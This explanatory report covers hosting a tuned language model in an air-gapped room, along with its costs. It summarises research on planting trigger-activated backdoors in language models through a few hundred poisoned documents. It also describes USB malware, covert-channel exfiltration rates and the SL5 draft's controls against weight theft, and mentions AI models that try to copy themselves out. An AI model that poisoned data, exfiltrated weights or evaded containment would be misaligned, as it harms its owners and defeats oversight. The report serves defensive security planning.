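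8. Load the files onto a local mirror, a server in the room from which all the other machines install their software.
9. Bring in the design files by the same route and train the adapter on them.
10. Test the result with planted secrets and with engineering questions whose answers the firm already knows.
11. Send the logs to another machine in the room. No outside security company can watch them, so a member of staff has to.
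12. Destroy old drives and disks. A transfer drive that has been inside should never go back to the staging machine, and a failed server disk cannot go back to its manufacturer, because it may hold the adapter.

The hardware has to be large enough for step 9. Sütfeld and Thore note that companies usually size on-site machines for running a model, but may also have to train there if their data must stay on site. Full fine-tuning stores four numbers for each parameter: the weight, its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and two running averages. At two bytes per number, these take up 560 GB for the firm's model, compared with 140 GB for running it. With LoRA, only the adapter's 100 million parameters need the extra numbers, which add less than 1 GB, although training also needs working memory for the text it processes.

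### Keeping it current

Every later update repeats most of this procedure. The firm could carry in one batch of fixes a month and keep a faster route for urgent ones. The air gap makes some fixes less urgent. For example, an outsider can no longer reach a flaw in the login page. But a flaw in the PDF reader stays urgent, because the firm keeps bringing in PDFs from clients.

Replacing the base model takes more work than updating the software. A LoRA adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights, so last year's adapter will not work properly on this year's base model. The firm has to train a new adapter and repeat the tests. It should keep the cleaned training data, the training settings and the test questions inside the room, along with the previous model in case the new one performs worse.

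If the model uses retrieval, staff can give it new facts without training the model by carrying in the week's new documents and adding them to its document store.

### What stops working without a network

Much software assumes an internet connection and fails without one, sometimes weeks after installation.

| What needs the network | What goes wrong | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Licence checks | The software stops when its grace period ends | A licence file or licence server in the room, agreed with the vendor before purchase |
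| Package downloads | Installation fails, or a program tries to fetch a missing file when it starts | The local mirror, with automatic downloads turned off |
| Time service | Clocks drift apart, so log entries no longer line up and some logins fail | A time server in the room |
| Cloud identity provider | Nobody can log in | A local account directory and smart cards |
| Certificate checks | Machines cannot find out whether someone has revoked a certificate | A local certificate authority and a list of revoked certificates |
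| Cloud fallback | No larger model is available when the local one fails | A second local model |

The time server needs its own clock. Many organisations use a GPS receiver, but its data arrive by radio instead of by hand, which could count as breaking the air gap under a strict definition. An atomic clock in the rack or a weekly manual correction by an administrator avoids this problem.

Gheorghe-Roman (2026), in *AI in the Dark*, a talk about taking an AI service into production in an air-gapped defence system, lists hallucination (confident false answers) among the problems that become harder, because the developers cannot simply switch to another provider's cloud model. The firm can instead keep a second model on the mirror, stored at lower precision to save memory. According to Sütfeld and Thore, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 150 GB of graphics memory at 16 bits per parameter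 but only about 40 GB at 4 bits, which fits on one large card. The compressed model will usually be slightly worse.

### Files that run code when loaded

Some file formats for model weights can carry code as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, long a common way to distribute models, can include instructions that the computer runs as soon as a program opens the file. An attacker who publishes a tampered model in this format can therefore run code on the inference server. The safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The firm should accept weights only in a format of that kind, and do any conversion on a throwaway machine outside the air-gapped room.

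Some models also come with their own Python code, which the inference software runs if the administrator allows it. A programmer should read this code before anyone brings it into the room, or the firm should choose a model that works without it.

Malicious code behind an air gap has no connection for sending out the adapter or receiving commands, but it can still delete files, change answers or hide data on a drive that someone will later carry out.

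Hashes and signatures do not prove that a file is safe to import. A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since somebody computed the published value. If an attacker replaced both the file and the hash on the download page, they will still match. A valid signature is stronger evidence because it shows that the holder of the publisher's private key approved the file, but a publisher can unknowingly sign a harmful file.

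### Hidden behaviour in weights and data

A model in a safe format, with a valid signature, can still contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has trained into the weights and that appears only after a particular trigger. For example, a model might give correct load limits except when a prompt contains a certain project code. Malware scanners will miss the backdoor because they look for programs, and it consists of ordinary numbers among 70 billion others. The firm's own tests will miss it too unless a question happens to include the trigger.

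An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model without access to its weights. Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. Adding harmful examples to training data is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents in which random text followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter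 model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

The result comes from a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour and does little harm. A backdoor that subtly changes load limits may well need more examples. The largest model tested was less than a fifth of the size of the firm's. Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but a short round of tuning is not a reliable way to remove one.

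The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which is more relevant to the firm. In a tuning set of 50,000 documents, 250 are only 0.5%, and a subcontractor could easily supply that many over a few years. The firm should record who supplied each document and leave outsiders' files out of the tuning set unless it needs them. With retrieval, a poisoned document can affect only the answers for which the software fetches it.

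Screening outside data offers only limited protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written five months after the poisoning result, treats harmful training examples and hidden instructions as a form of malicious code. It requires companies to hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until automated screening has passed it, with stricter thresholds for training data than for less risky material. People then review all or a sample of what the software has quarantined. Companies also record which version of the detector checked each item, so that they can scan it again when detection improves. However, the draft describes the best available detectors as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

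Viggh and Tsagaratos list hidden biases that could influence executive decisions among the dangers of cloud models, and recommend air-gapped systems instead. An air gap does not remove this danger, because a downloaded model keeps its biases. The firm's best protection is to check anything that matters by other means, such as having an engineer confirm a load limit with an ordinary calculation, whichever model suggested it.

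### Isolated models in use

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, received a model in much the way described above. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. The lab installed the model on its Venado supercomputer, which was running it on a classified network by August (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

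Vox describes the lab's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet. Staff use the model from their own desktops, and scientists at the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore laboratories use it too, so the closed system must be a network that covers several sites. Moving Venado onto the secure network cut off some research projects that had been using it. Vox's April 2026 article named only one model, o3, which was then about a year old.

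On 1 May 2026 the War Department, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, announced a much larger deployment. SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would put advanced AI on its classified Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 networks hold information classified up to secret and Level 7 networks hold highly restricted data. The announcement does not call the networks air-gapped.

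Anthropic was missing from the list because of a contract dispute. It wanted to rule out uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". In September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that, regardless of the dispute, relying on one model had been a mistake because the best model changes so often.

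A fast-tracked replacement on classified networks was still unfinished more than four months after the May announcement. A dispute with a supplier would affect the engineering firm less, because it already has the open weights on its own disks. But switching to a better model would take the same work, which is another reason to keep reusable training data and tests.

Palantir, a company that sells data software to governments, now offers a package for organisations that want to tune a model themselves. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that US agencies can run Nvidia's Nemotron open models on isolated systems, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Palantir's software handles deployment, permissions and audit records. The article describes a product launch and names no agency that uses the package. It also defines isolation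 as having no connection to "unsecured" networks, which could still allow connections to secured ones, so a buyer should ask which outside networks the system connects to.

### Nuclear power plants

Civilian nuclear operators have similar worries about their data but much smaller budgets for AI. Sütfeld and Thore interviewed nine employees of the four companies that run the five nuclear plants in Sweden and Finland. All four require AI servers to be on their own premises and reachable only over the company's internal network. This corresponds to the access-control level, perhaps with some physical restrictions, but it is not an air gap.

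The companies disagreed about whether data may leave the plant that produced it. Some rules keep all of it on site, while others probably allow processing elsewhere in the same company. The study adds that the rules for training data may reasonably apply to the trained model as well. A company with several plants might then be unable to train one model on records from all of them.

One company was testing a small open model offline, but it could handle only a few documents at a time, a serious limitation because the plants together probably store over ten million. Two plants were trying Microsoft's Copilot, a cloud service, and at least one of them could use it only with public data, although almost every use the companies wanted required classified documents. The interviews date from 2024, and open models have improved a great deal since, so the offline test is weak evidence of what such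 a plant could run today.

Ontario Power Generation in Canada tried training a model from scratch. The single-processor model, described in *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants*, is about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Its developers trained it on 20 passes through one public textbook on Canadian reactors. The model learned words such as "Darlington", the name of a nuclear station, but its output usually became incoherent after a few tokens. It could process only 256 tokens at once, which is less than a page.

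This was a feasibility test, because the developers used no confidential data and did not put the model into service, but the process would also work behind an air gap. The test is also a good argument against training a model from scratch, since one textbook contains far too little text to teach a model ordinary language. The developers suggest training an existing model further as a next step, which is what the engineering firm does.

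### The SL5 draft's network

The most demanding published design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wrote the draft standard. The design is intended for an AI company close to automating its own research, and it puts one isolated area inside another.

The outer area, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. Researchers work there, at one or more sites. The network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the most valuable models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including the training, inference and fine-tuning systems. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. People elsewhere in the network can send prompts and receive answers, but they cannot open the weight files, and a hardware limit on outgoing data makes it impractical to copy the weights through the same connection.

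Only approved software runs in an enclave. Developers have to write and test a program elsewhere and have it cryptographically signed, and the AI chips themselves check the signature before running anything. Developers therefore cannot work by typing commands in the enclave, as they normally would, and an intruder who takes over the surrounding computer cannot simply start a program that copies the weights. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place on confined machines outside the enclaves.

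Even if each program is signed separately, an intruder who controls the order in which they run could combine harmless operations to send out weights. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of numbers and another might send results out of the enclave. The draft suggests that the chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or that developers could combine many small operations into larger ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together.

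Sites in the outer network exchange data over links encrypted by at least two devices in series, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect to each other directly, and transfers above the outgoing limit have to travel on encrypted drives. These restrictions could rule out training one model across several sites, because the machines normally exchange updates every few seconds. The draft mentions a speculative alternative in which a courier carries the updates once a day.

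The draft calls both the network and the enclaves air-gapped. Strictly, an enclave is not air-gapped from the rest of the network, because prompts and answers cross the boundary by cable. The outer network is air-gapped only if the lines between its sites use only the organisation's own equipment. If a telephone company carries the traffic, the isolation depends on encryption.

The task force is also unsure whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row. It doubts that suitable chips will be available in time. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection still depends on the main processor, and Nvidia's security promises exclude physical attacks. The task force also asks how far to separate an enclave from its surroundings (by rack, room or building) and how to keep a link working when an encryption device fails and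 blocks all traffic.

Another open question is who should certify such a site. The draft lets a company's security chief do it, whereas a government would send its own inspectors. The task force asks how much assurance self-certification gives. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. It classes AI models that try to copy themselves out as an insider threat, but leaves specific defences against them to later versions.

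## How do air gaps fail, and how much can get out?

Malware has crossed air gaps since at least 2005, mostly on USB drives. Once malware is inside, what it can steal depends on the size of the data and the speed of the route out. A whole language model is too big for most hidden channels, but the firm's adapter, documents and encryption keys are much smaller.

### Malware on USB drives

The best-known case is Stuxnet, which reached a computer at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility in 2009 and probably did substantial damage to the country's nuclear programme. It exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, the files that point to other files or programs. The flaw let Stuxnet's code run from a USB drive without the user opening anything on it.

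Agent.btz, a program that copied itself from drive to drive, got into the US military's classified networks in 2008. *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (Antipov, 2026) traces the Pentagon's fourteen months of embarrassment to a trip to get flash drives from a nearby stall.

The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) then known to target air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, attacked Windows, and spied on their targets. Even Stuxnet, which is famous for sabotage, collected information about engineering projects on the machines it infected, according to SecurityWeek.

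Most of these frameworks were what ESET calls "connected". The attacker first infects an internet-connected office computer, often by email. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, malware puts malicious code on the drive, which infects an isolated machine when the user plugs it in there. The code then copies files onto the drive, and the office computer sends them to the attacker when the drive comes back. In the rarer "offline" type, no internet-connected computer is involved, so someone on site has to prepare the drive and collect it afterwards. That person may be an insider. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) discusses the insider threat to India's air-gapped defence networks, following a warning from the country's air force chief.

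About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attacker had to decide in advance what to steal. The others could also receive commands, though usually just a few simple ones, such as copying files whose names matched a pattern.

Over three quarters relied on malicious shortcuts or on autorun, a Windows feature that starts a program when someone inserts a drive. Microsoft had fixed more than ten critical flaws related to shortcuts in the previous decade, but an air-gapped machine gets such fixes only when somebody carries them in. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, warns that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or employees' bad habits.

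### Newer cases

GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats, used custom tools against air-gapped systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. It also attacked a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024, according to Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe*. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that in its latest attacks, the group used some infected computers to collect files, some to pass on commands and others to send the stolen files out. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* counts at least three thefts from European governments, although the embassy belonged to a South Asian country.

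In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered another set of tools. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. It works roughly like this:

1. The victim opens a malicious shortcut on a connected computer. A news article appears as a decoy while the shortcut installs malware.
2. When someone plugs in a USB drive with at least 2 GB free, the malware hides the files on it and puts shortcuts with the same names in their place.
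3. Someone takes the drive to an isolated machine and clicks on what looks like their own document, which infects that machine.
4. Another program uses a hidden folder on the drive to bring in commands and take out data.

A drive with 2 GB free can hold ten copies of the firm's adapter. Park names no victims and infers the likely targets from the decoy, an Arabic translation of an article from a North Korean newspaper. The discovery therefore shows that attackers are still building such tools, but it doesn't show that this one has reached an isolated network.

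Carelessness alone can also bring malware across an air gap. On 15 September 2026 Japan's army published its findings on an infected USB drive at a regional headquarters near Osaka. 三村 (2026), in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*, reports that a soldier had brought the drive in against the rules. The headquarters registered it as equipment while responding to the 2024 Noto earthquake. Staff used it from April 2024, including on systems cut off from the internet, without ever doing the virus check that the rules required at every use. They did not discover the malware until February 2025.

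Accounts differ on how serious the USB malware incident in Japan's military was. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) summarises a Nikkei investigation, based on leaked documents, that described counterfeit drives and linked them to Chinese hacking operations. According to CyberInsider, Nikkei put the number of affected computers at more than 50, including some used for classified command. The defence ministry says it found no spread to other systems and no leak, and that the malware was an old type that only copied itself. The ministry has not confirmed any link to China. The two accounts may be compatible if "affected" means only that someone had plugged an infected drive into those computers.

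The Japanese government then planned a survey of USB use in local governments nationwide (Nakanishi, 2026, *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident*). Mie Prefecture checked 12,357 drives and found malware on 47. Employees personally owned 3,789 of the drives checked (三村, 2026, *三重県、USBメモリ1万2,357個の調査を完了 マルウェア 47個を確認、私物USB 3,789個は全廃*). The malware was reportedly old and inactive and had done no damage (林, 2026, *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知 陸自の報道受け1万個超を一斉調査*).

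That is about one infected drive in 263. If the engineering firm let staff bring in 100 drives with the same infection rate, there would be a 32% chance that at least one carried malware. The firm's transfer procedure, which uses new, numbered drives and scans every file, is meant to prevent this.

### What the record may miss

ESET found no confirmed attack in which malware sent data across an air gap by sound, light or radio, and it advises organisations to deal with USB drives first. That is sensible, but the count of 17 out of 17 for USB drives probably overstates how dominant they are.

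Security companies find much of the malware they know about through products on customers' computers, which report back over the internet. Isolated machines send no reports, and ESET acknowledges that this is a significant blind spot. USBStealer, which may have been the first malware to target such machines, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. An attack by radio could be even harder to discover, because investigators can examine an infected drive later, but a signal disappears as soon as it stops. They could still find the malware that produced the signal, but only if they had a reason to look.

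All 17 frameworks in the survey attacked Windows, but inference servers usually run Linux. These frameworks could infect a Windows terminal or import machine, but would not run on a Linux server. A tampered model file that runs code when loaded could still infect the server.

### Accidental connections and forgotten radios

ESET studied only malware built to cross air gaps, so its survey does not show how often an isolated network has an ordinary connection that nobody intended. The engineering firm could create one in several ways:

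- Many servers contain a small second computer for remote maintenance, with its own network socket. A technician may plug it into the office network out of habit.
- A supplier's laptop may connect to the server by cable while its Wi-Fi is still on. The laptop can then pass data between the two networks.
- A phone charging from a USB port can offer the computer its mobile internet connection.
- Printers, keyboards and motherboards often include Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, whether or not the buyer wanted it.
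- If the room started out at the physical-restriction level, someone may have left the cable to the backup system in place.

Such a connection can be far more useful to a thief than a covert signal because it can transmit the adapter in seconds. The thief also needs no special tools, since ordinary malware will use any internet connection it finds.

The firm should remove wireless hardware instead of turning it off in the settings, because software can turn it back on. It should also trace every cable from end to end, and search for radio signals after each repair. Another simple test is to have a machine inside the room try to contact one of the firm's outside servers every few minutes. If a message arrives, the air gap has failed, and the firm knows roughly when. If no message arrives, that is only weak evidence that the gap is intact, because an unintended connection may lead somewhere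 else or start from a different machine.

### Signals from an infected machine

Computers give off heat, sound, light and radio waves as they work. Malware can encode data by varying one of these, and a nearby receiver can read it. Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has published many such experiments. BitWhisper used heat, AirHopper and RAMBO used radio, and LED-it-GO used the disk-activity light. A German team had already sent data between laptops in 2013 using sound that people can barely hear.

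| Signal | Highest reported rate | Range | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (BitWhisper) | 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | A second infected computer |
| Sound | About 20 bits a second | 20 m | A second infected computer with a microphone |
| Radio to a phone (AirHopper) | 480 bits a second | 7 m | A phone that can receive FM radio |
| Radio from memory chips (RAMBO) | 1,000 bits a second | 7 m | A radio receiver with an antenna |
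| Disk light (LED-it-GO) | 4,000 bits a second | Line of sight | A light sensor |

These are laboratory results, and noise, walls and distance will usually reduce them.

All five methods require the attacker to have already infected the isolated machine, and a receiver to stay within range for the whole transfer. If the receiver is a computer, the attacker must infect that too. An attacker who can get infected USB drives in and out has little need for these methods, which may explain why ESET found no real cases of their use.

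The methods become more relevant if drives can enter but never leave. The firm destroys its transfer drives after use, so malware that arrives on one cannot use it to send stolen files out, and a covert signal is one of the few remaining routes. The phone ban removes the most convenient receiver, and a firm worried about state agencies can add electromagnetic shielding. It can also cover or disconnect the disk light at almost no cost.

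*SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how malware on a compromised computer can leak data by controlling USB power, including by changing how a connected phone charges. Someone who plugs in a phone only to charge it may therefore be providing the receiver, which strengthens the case for the phone ban.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the rate of the channel:

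time = size / rate.

File sizes are usually given in bytes and signal rates in bits, and a byte is eight bits. The 140 GB model is therefore 1.12 trillion bits, which would take about 35 years to send at 1,000 bits a second.

The table compares that signal with two faster routes: a connection limited to 10 kilobytes (kB) a second and a portable drive that writes 400 MB a second. A page of text is about 3,000 characters, or 3 kB. The 2 TB model represents a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. RAND (2024) says the weights of such models reach terabytes.

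| What leaves | Covert signal, 1,000 bits/s | Limited connection, 10 kB/s | Portable drive, 400 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page of text | 24 seconds | 0.3 seconds | Almost instantly |
| Adapter, 200 MB | 18.5 days | 5.6 hours | Half a second |
| Tuned model, 140 GB | 35 years | 162 days | 6 minutes |
| Frontier model, 2 TB | 507 years | 6.3 years | 83 minutes |

Covert signals are therefore impractical for stealing a whole model. The adapter is a borderline case, because the malware would have to transmit continuously for 18.5 days while a receiver stayed within a few metres. If the firm searches the room every week, it has at least two chances to find the receiver before the transfer ends.

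Documents are more exposed than weights. The same signal could carry about 66,000 pages of text in the time it takes to send the adapter. A thief who wants one client's bid needs only a few pages and could have them within minutes.

Encryption keys are smaller still. A typical key has 256 bits, which could leak in about a quarter of a second at 1,000 bits a second, in 13 seconds by sound, or in 32 hours by heat. A thief who had already stolen an encrypted backup of the model could then decrypt it, even though the weights never crossed the air gap. The firm should therefore keep its backups inside the secured area, or encrypt them with a key that it stores in separate hardware and never loads into the server's memory.

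The formula uses the full size of the weights, but malware could compress them before sending them, so a security plan should use the compressed size. At 4 bits per number, the 140 GB model shrinks to 35 GB, which cuts every time in its row by three quarters. If the adapter still works after the same compression, sending it by covert signal takes less than five days.

### Limiting outgoing traffic

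A defender can use the same formula to slow a thief down. If hardware limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, even an intruder who controls every computer inside cannot copy them out faster than that limit. The limit has to cover every outgoing connection, including logs and backups. It then also slows the removal of weights that malware has hidden in ordinary answers, because it applies to every byte, whatever its content.

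The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* makes such a limit the main safeguard against theft over the network from its Weight Enclaves. It gives no figure, so companies must choose one based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect. They must also test whether data can escape and monitor traffic for unusual patterns and hidden data, and the limit is there in case that monitoring fails.

At 10 kB a second, a 2 TB model would take more than six years to copy out and would probably be obsolete by then. The firm's 140 GB model would take about 160 days, or 40 if the thief compressed it. Client drawings may need protection for decades. The method therefore protects frontier models better than the smaller ones that most organisations run.

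The SL5 draft assumes that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and requires other controls where they are not. The firm can check this assumption against its own limit on outgoing data, which cannot be lower than the 80 MB of answers that its staff receive each day. If malware used the whole allowance, it would need nearly five years to extract the 140 GB model, but only two and a half days to extract the adapter.

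A thief needs only the adapter, which doesn't meet the condition. Full fine-tuning would force the thief to move up to 140 GB, but it also leaked more training data than LoRA in Wang and Li's experiments. The firm would do better to keep LoRA and rely on other controls, such as encrypting the adapter and allowing only approved programs to run on the server.

Frontier companies have a different problem with these rate limits. Their models produce far more text, so a limit low enough to stop a thief may also be too low for the company's own work. However, rate limits work even if nobody notices the intruder, and a given limit would become more effective if frontier models keep growing, as RAND expects. Experts could easily disagree about whether to use such limits. RAND based its advice on interviews with 32 experts and reports "occasional significant disagreements" among them.

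If each token takes up 4 bytes, a connection of 10 kB a second carries 2,500 tokens a second, enough for 50 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A company that wants 5,000 such agents working for researchers outside the enclave needs a connection of 1 MB a second, which could carry a 2 TB model out in 23 days.

The draft suggests that a company can send out less by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, combining results before sending them, or removing the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. A powerful model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out. If nine tenths of the text stayed inside, the 5,000 agents would need only 100 kB a second, and the theft would take about 230 days. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly the company replaces its models and how soon it would detect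 the intruder.

No practical limit on outgoing data protects a secret that fits on a page. In a later report, RAND notes that insights into how to build better models can leak through conversations or what is visible on a screen. A bid price, which is only a few bytes long, can leak in the same ways.

The encrypted drives used for larger transfers also bypass the limit, and copying the 2 TB model to one takes 83 minutes. A company that limits its network this strictly therefore needs equally strict rules about who may copy data to a drive, who holds the key and who checks its contents.

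## What does each level cost?

Equipment accounts for only a small part of the difference in cost between the levels. Most of the difference comes from paying people to run the system and from the time everyone else loses when using it. An organisation that hosts its own model also gives up some quality at every level, because it cannot download the best models.

### A yearly budget

Suppose the engineering firm pays $60 an hour for staff time, or $120,000 a year for a full-time post of 2,000 hours, and $160,000 for a server with four 80 GB GPUs that lasts four years. All the figures in the table are round assumptions, not suppliers' quotes, and a real firm could easily pay half or twice as much.

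| Yearly cost | Access-control | Physical-restriction | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main server | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Spare capacity | $10,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Electricity | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff to run the system | $120,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Watching the logs | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Secured room and terminals | – | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Carrying data in and out | – | – | $45,000 |
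| Total | $205,000 | $290,000 | $400,000 |

At the first two levels, the spare is a one-GPU machine that runs a compressed copy of the model during repairs. The air-gapped firm buys a full second server because its supplier cannot diagnose faults remotely, so repairs will take longer. The extra half post at the second and third levels covers escorts, inspections and the phone ban. An outside security company monitors the logs for $30,000 a year at the first two levels. It cannot connect to the air-gapped system, so an employee there spends half their time monitoring the logs.

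The room costs $200,000 to build, spread over ten years, and has 20 terminals at $1,000 each. Carrying data takes two people two days a month for updates and two hours a week for new documents. That comes to 584 hours of work a year, which costs about $35,000. The drives and the machines that check them add $10,000.

For comparison, the firm could rent a cloud model if its contracts allowed it. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If 400 people each receive 50 answers a day, and each answer uses 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the firm pays $400 a day, or $100,000 over 250 working days. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost twice that. Models that reason at length before answering would cost more, because providers usually charge for the reasoning as output.

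At this level of use, the local server, its spare and their electricity together cost $55,000, which is less than the cloud model. Staff costs make the local system more expensive overall. With ten questions a day instead of 50, the cloud bill would fall to $20,000, while the local costs would hardly change.

### The time users lose

The table leaves out staff time, which may be the largest cost. At the physical-restriction level, people have to leave their desks to use the model. If each of the 400 people makes one trip a day, and walking, putting away a phone and logging in take ten minutes, the firm loses about 16,700 hours a year. At $60 an hour, that is $1 million, or more than three times the rest of the budget for that level.

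The room would also be crowded. Twenty terminals can hold 480 sessions of 20 minutes in an eight-hour day, so 400 visitors would fit only if their visits were spread almost evenly through the day. Many would stop using the model for small questions, which would save them the trip but lose them the model's help. If only 40 people have work that needs the secured model, the lost time costs $100,000, and the other 360 can work at their desks with a separate model tuned on less sensitive files.

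Work inside the room is slower too. An engineer cannot paste an answer into a report on an office laptop, and has to retype it or ask someone to export it. If documents are transferred across an air gap weekly, the newest drawing in the store may be a week old. The model also has no connection to office software, so it cannot act as an agent there.

RAND interviewed experts about protecting model weights and found that they disagreed most about measures that hurt productivity. Those experts were considering frontier AI companies, where an hour of a researcher's lost time may cost far more than $60.

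### How far downloadable models lag

All three levels can run the same open-weight model, so the loss of quality begins with the decision to host locally. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this loss on a common scale of benchmark scores. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

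Other measures give broadly similar results. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. For slightly older models, the UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A firm that uses its local model to search its own software for flaws may therefore face an attacker with a better one.

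The firm should expect a longer lag than these figures suggest, because developers cannot see the firm's own questions. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can tune their models towards tests they can see.

The leading open-weight models are also too big for the firm's server. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 16 times as many as the firm's model. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 550 GB, while the four GPUs have 320 GB in total. Smaller models are usually weaker.

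### Why yearly updates make it worse

An installed model's score stays the same, so its lag grows by one day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If each model is L days behind when it goes into service and the firm replaces it after T days, the lag grows from L to L + T and averages L + T/2.

Suppose an organisation has hardware for these large models and needs 30 days after release to import, tune and test one. If every replacement is just as fresh, the lags are:

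| Base model | Replaced every three months | Replaced once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 to 6 months | 3 to 15 months |
| Amazon Ergo | 7 to 10 months | 7 to 19 months |

By the end of a yearly update cycle, the delay in updating reduces quality more than the choice of base model does. A team can update an air-gapped model more often than once a year, but each replacement requires another round of transfers, training and tests, so a small team will be tempted to put it off.

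How much the lag matters depends on the work. A model that is 15 months behind can still find a clause in a contract or put a letter into house style. The firm will notice the lag more in hard calculations, programming and long tasks that the model has to do by itself.

### Chinese base models

Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, the firm also has to decide whether to use one. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned American companies against doing so. In the foreword to their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

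The committees found that companies choose Chinese models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of these models summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on each.

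Some of the chairmen's concerns apply less to a firm that hosts its own copy of a model. The chairmen acknowledge that user data are much less likely to go straight to China if the model runs on American servers, and an air gap lowers the risk further. They also warn that some licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The firm can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but it might not get the next version.

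The committees' concern about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss. They found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This is a good reason to be careful, although a backdoor in an American or European model would be just as hard to find.

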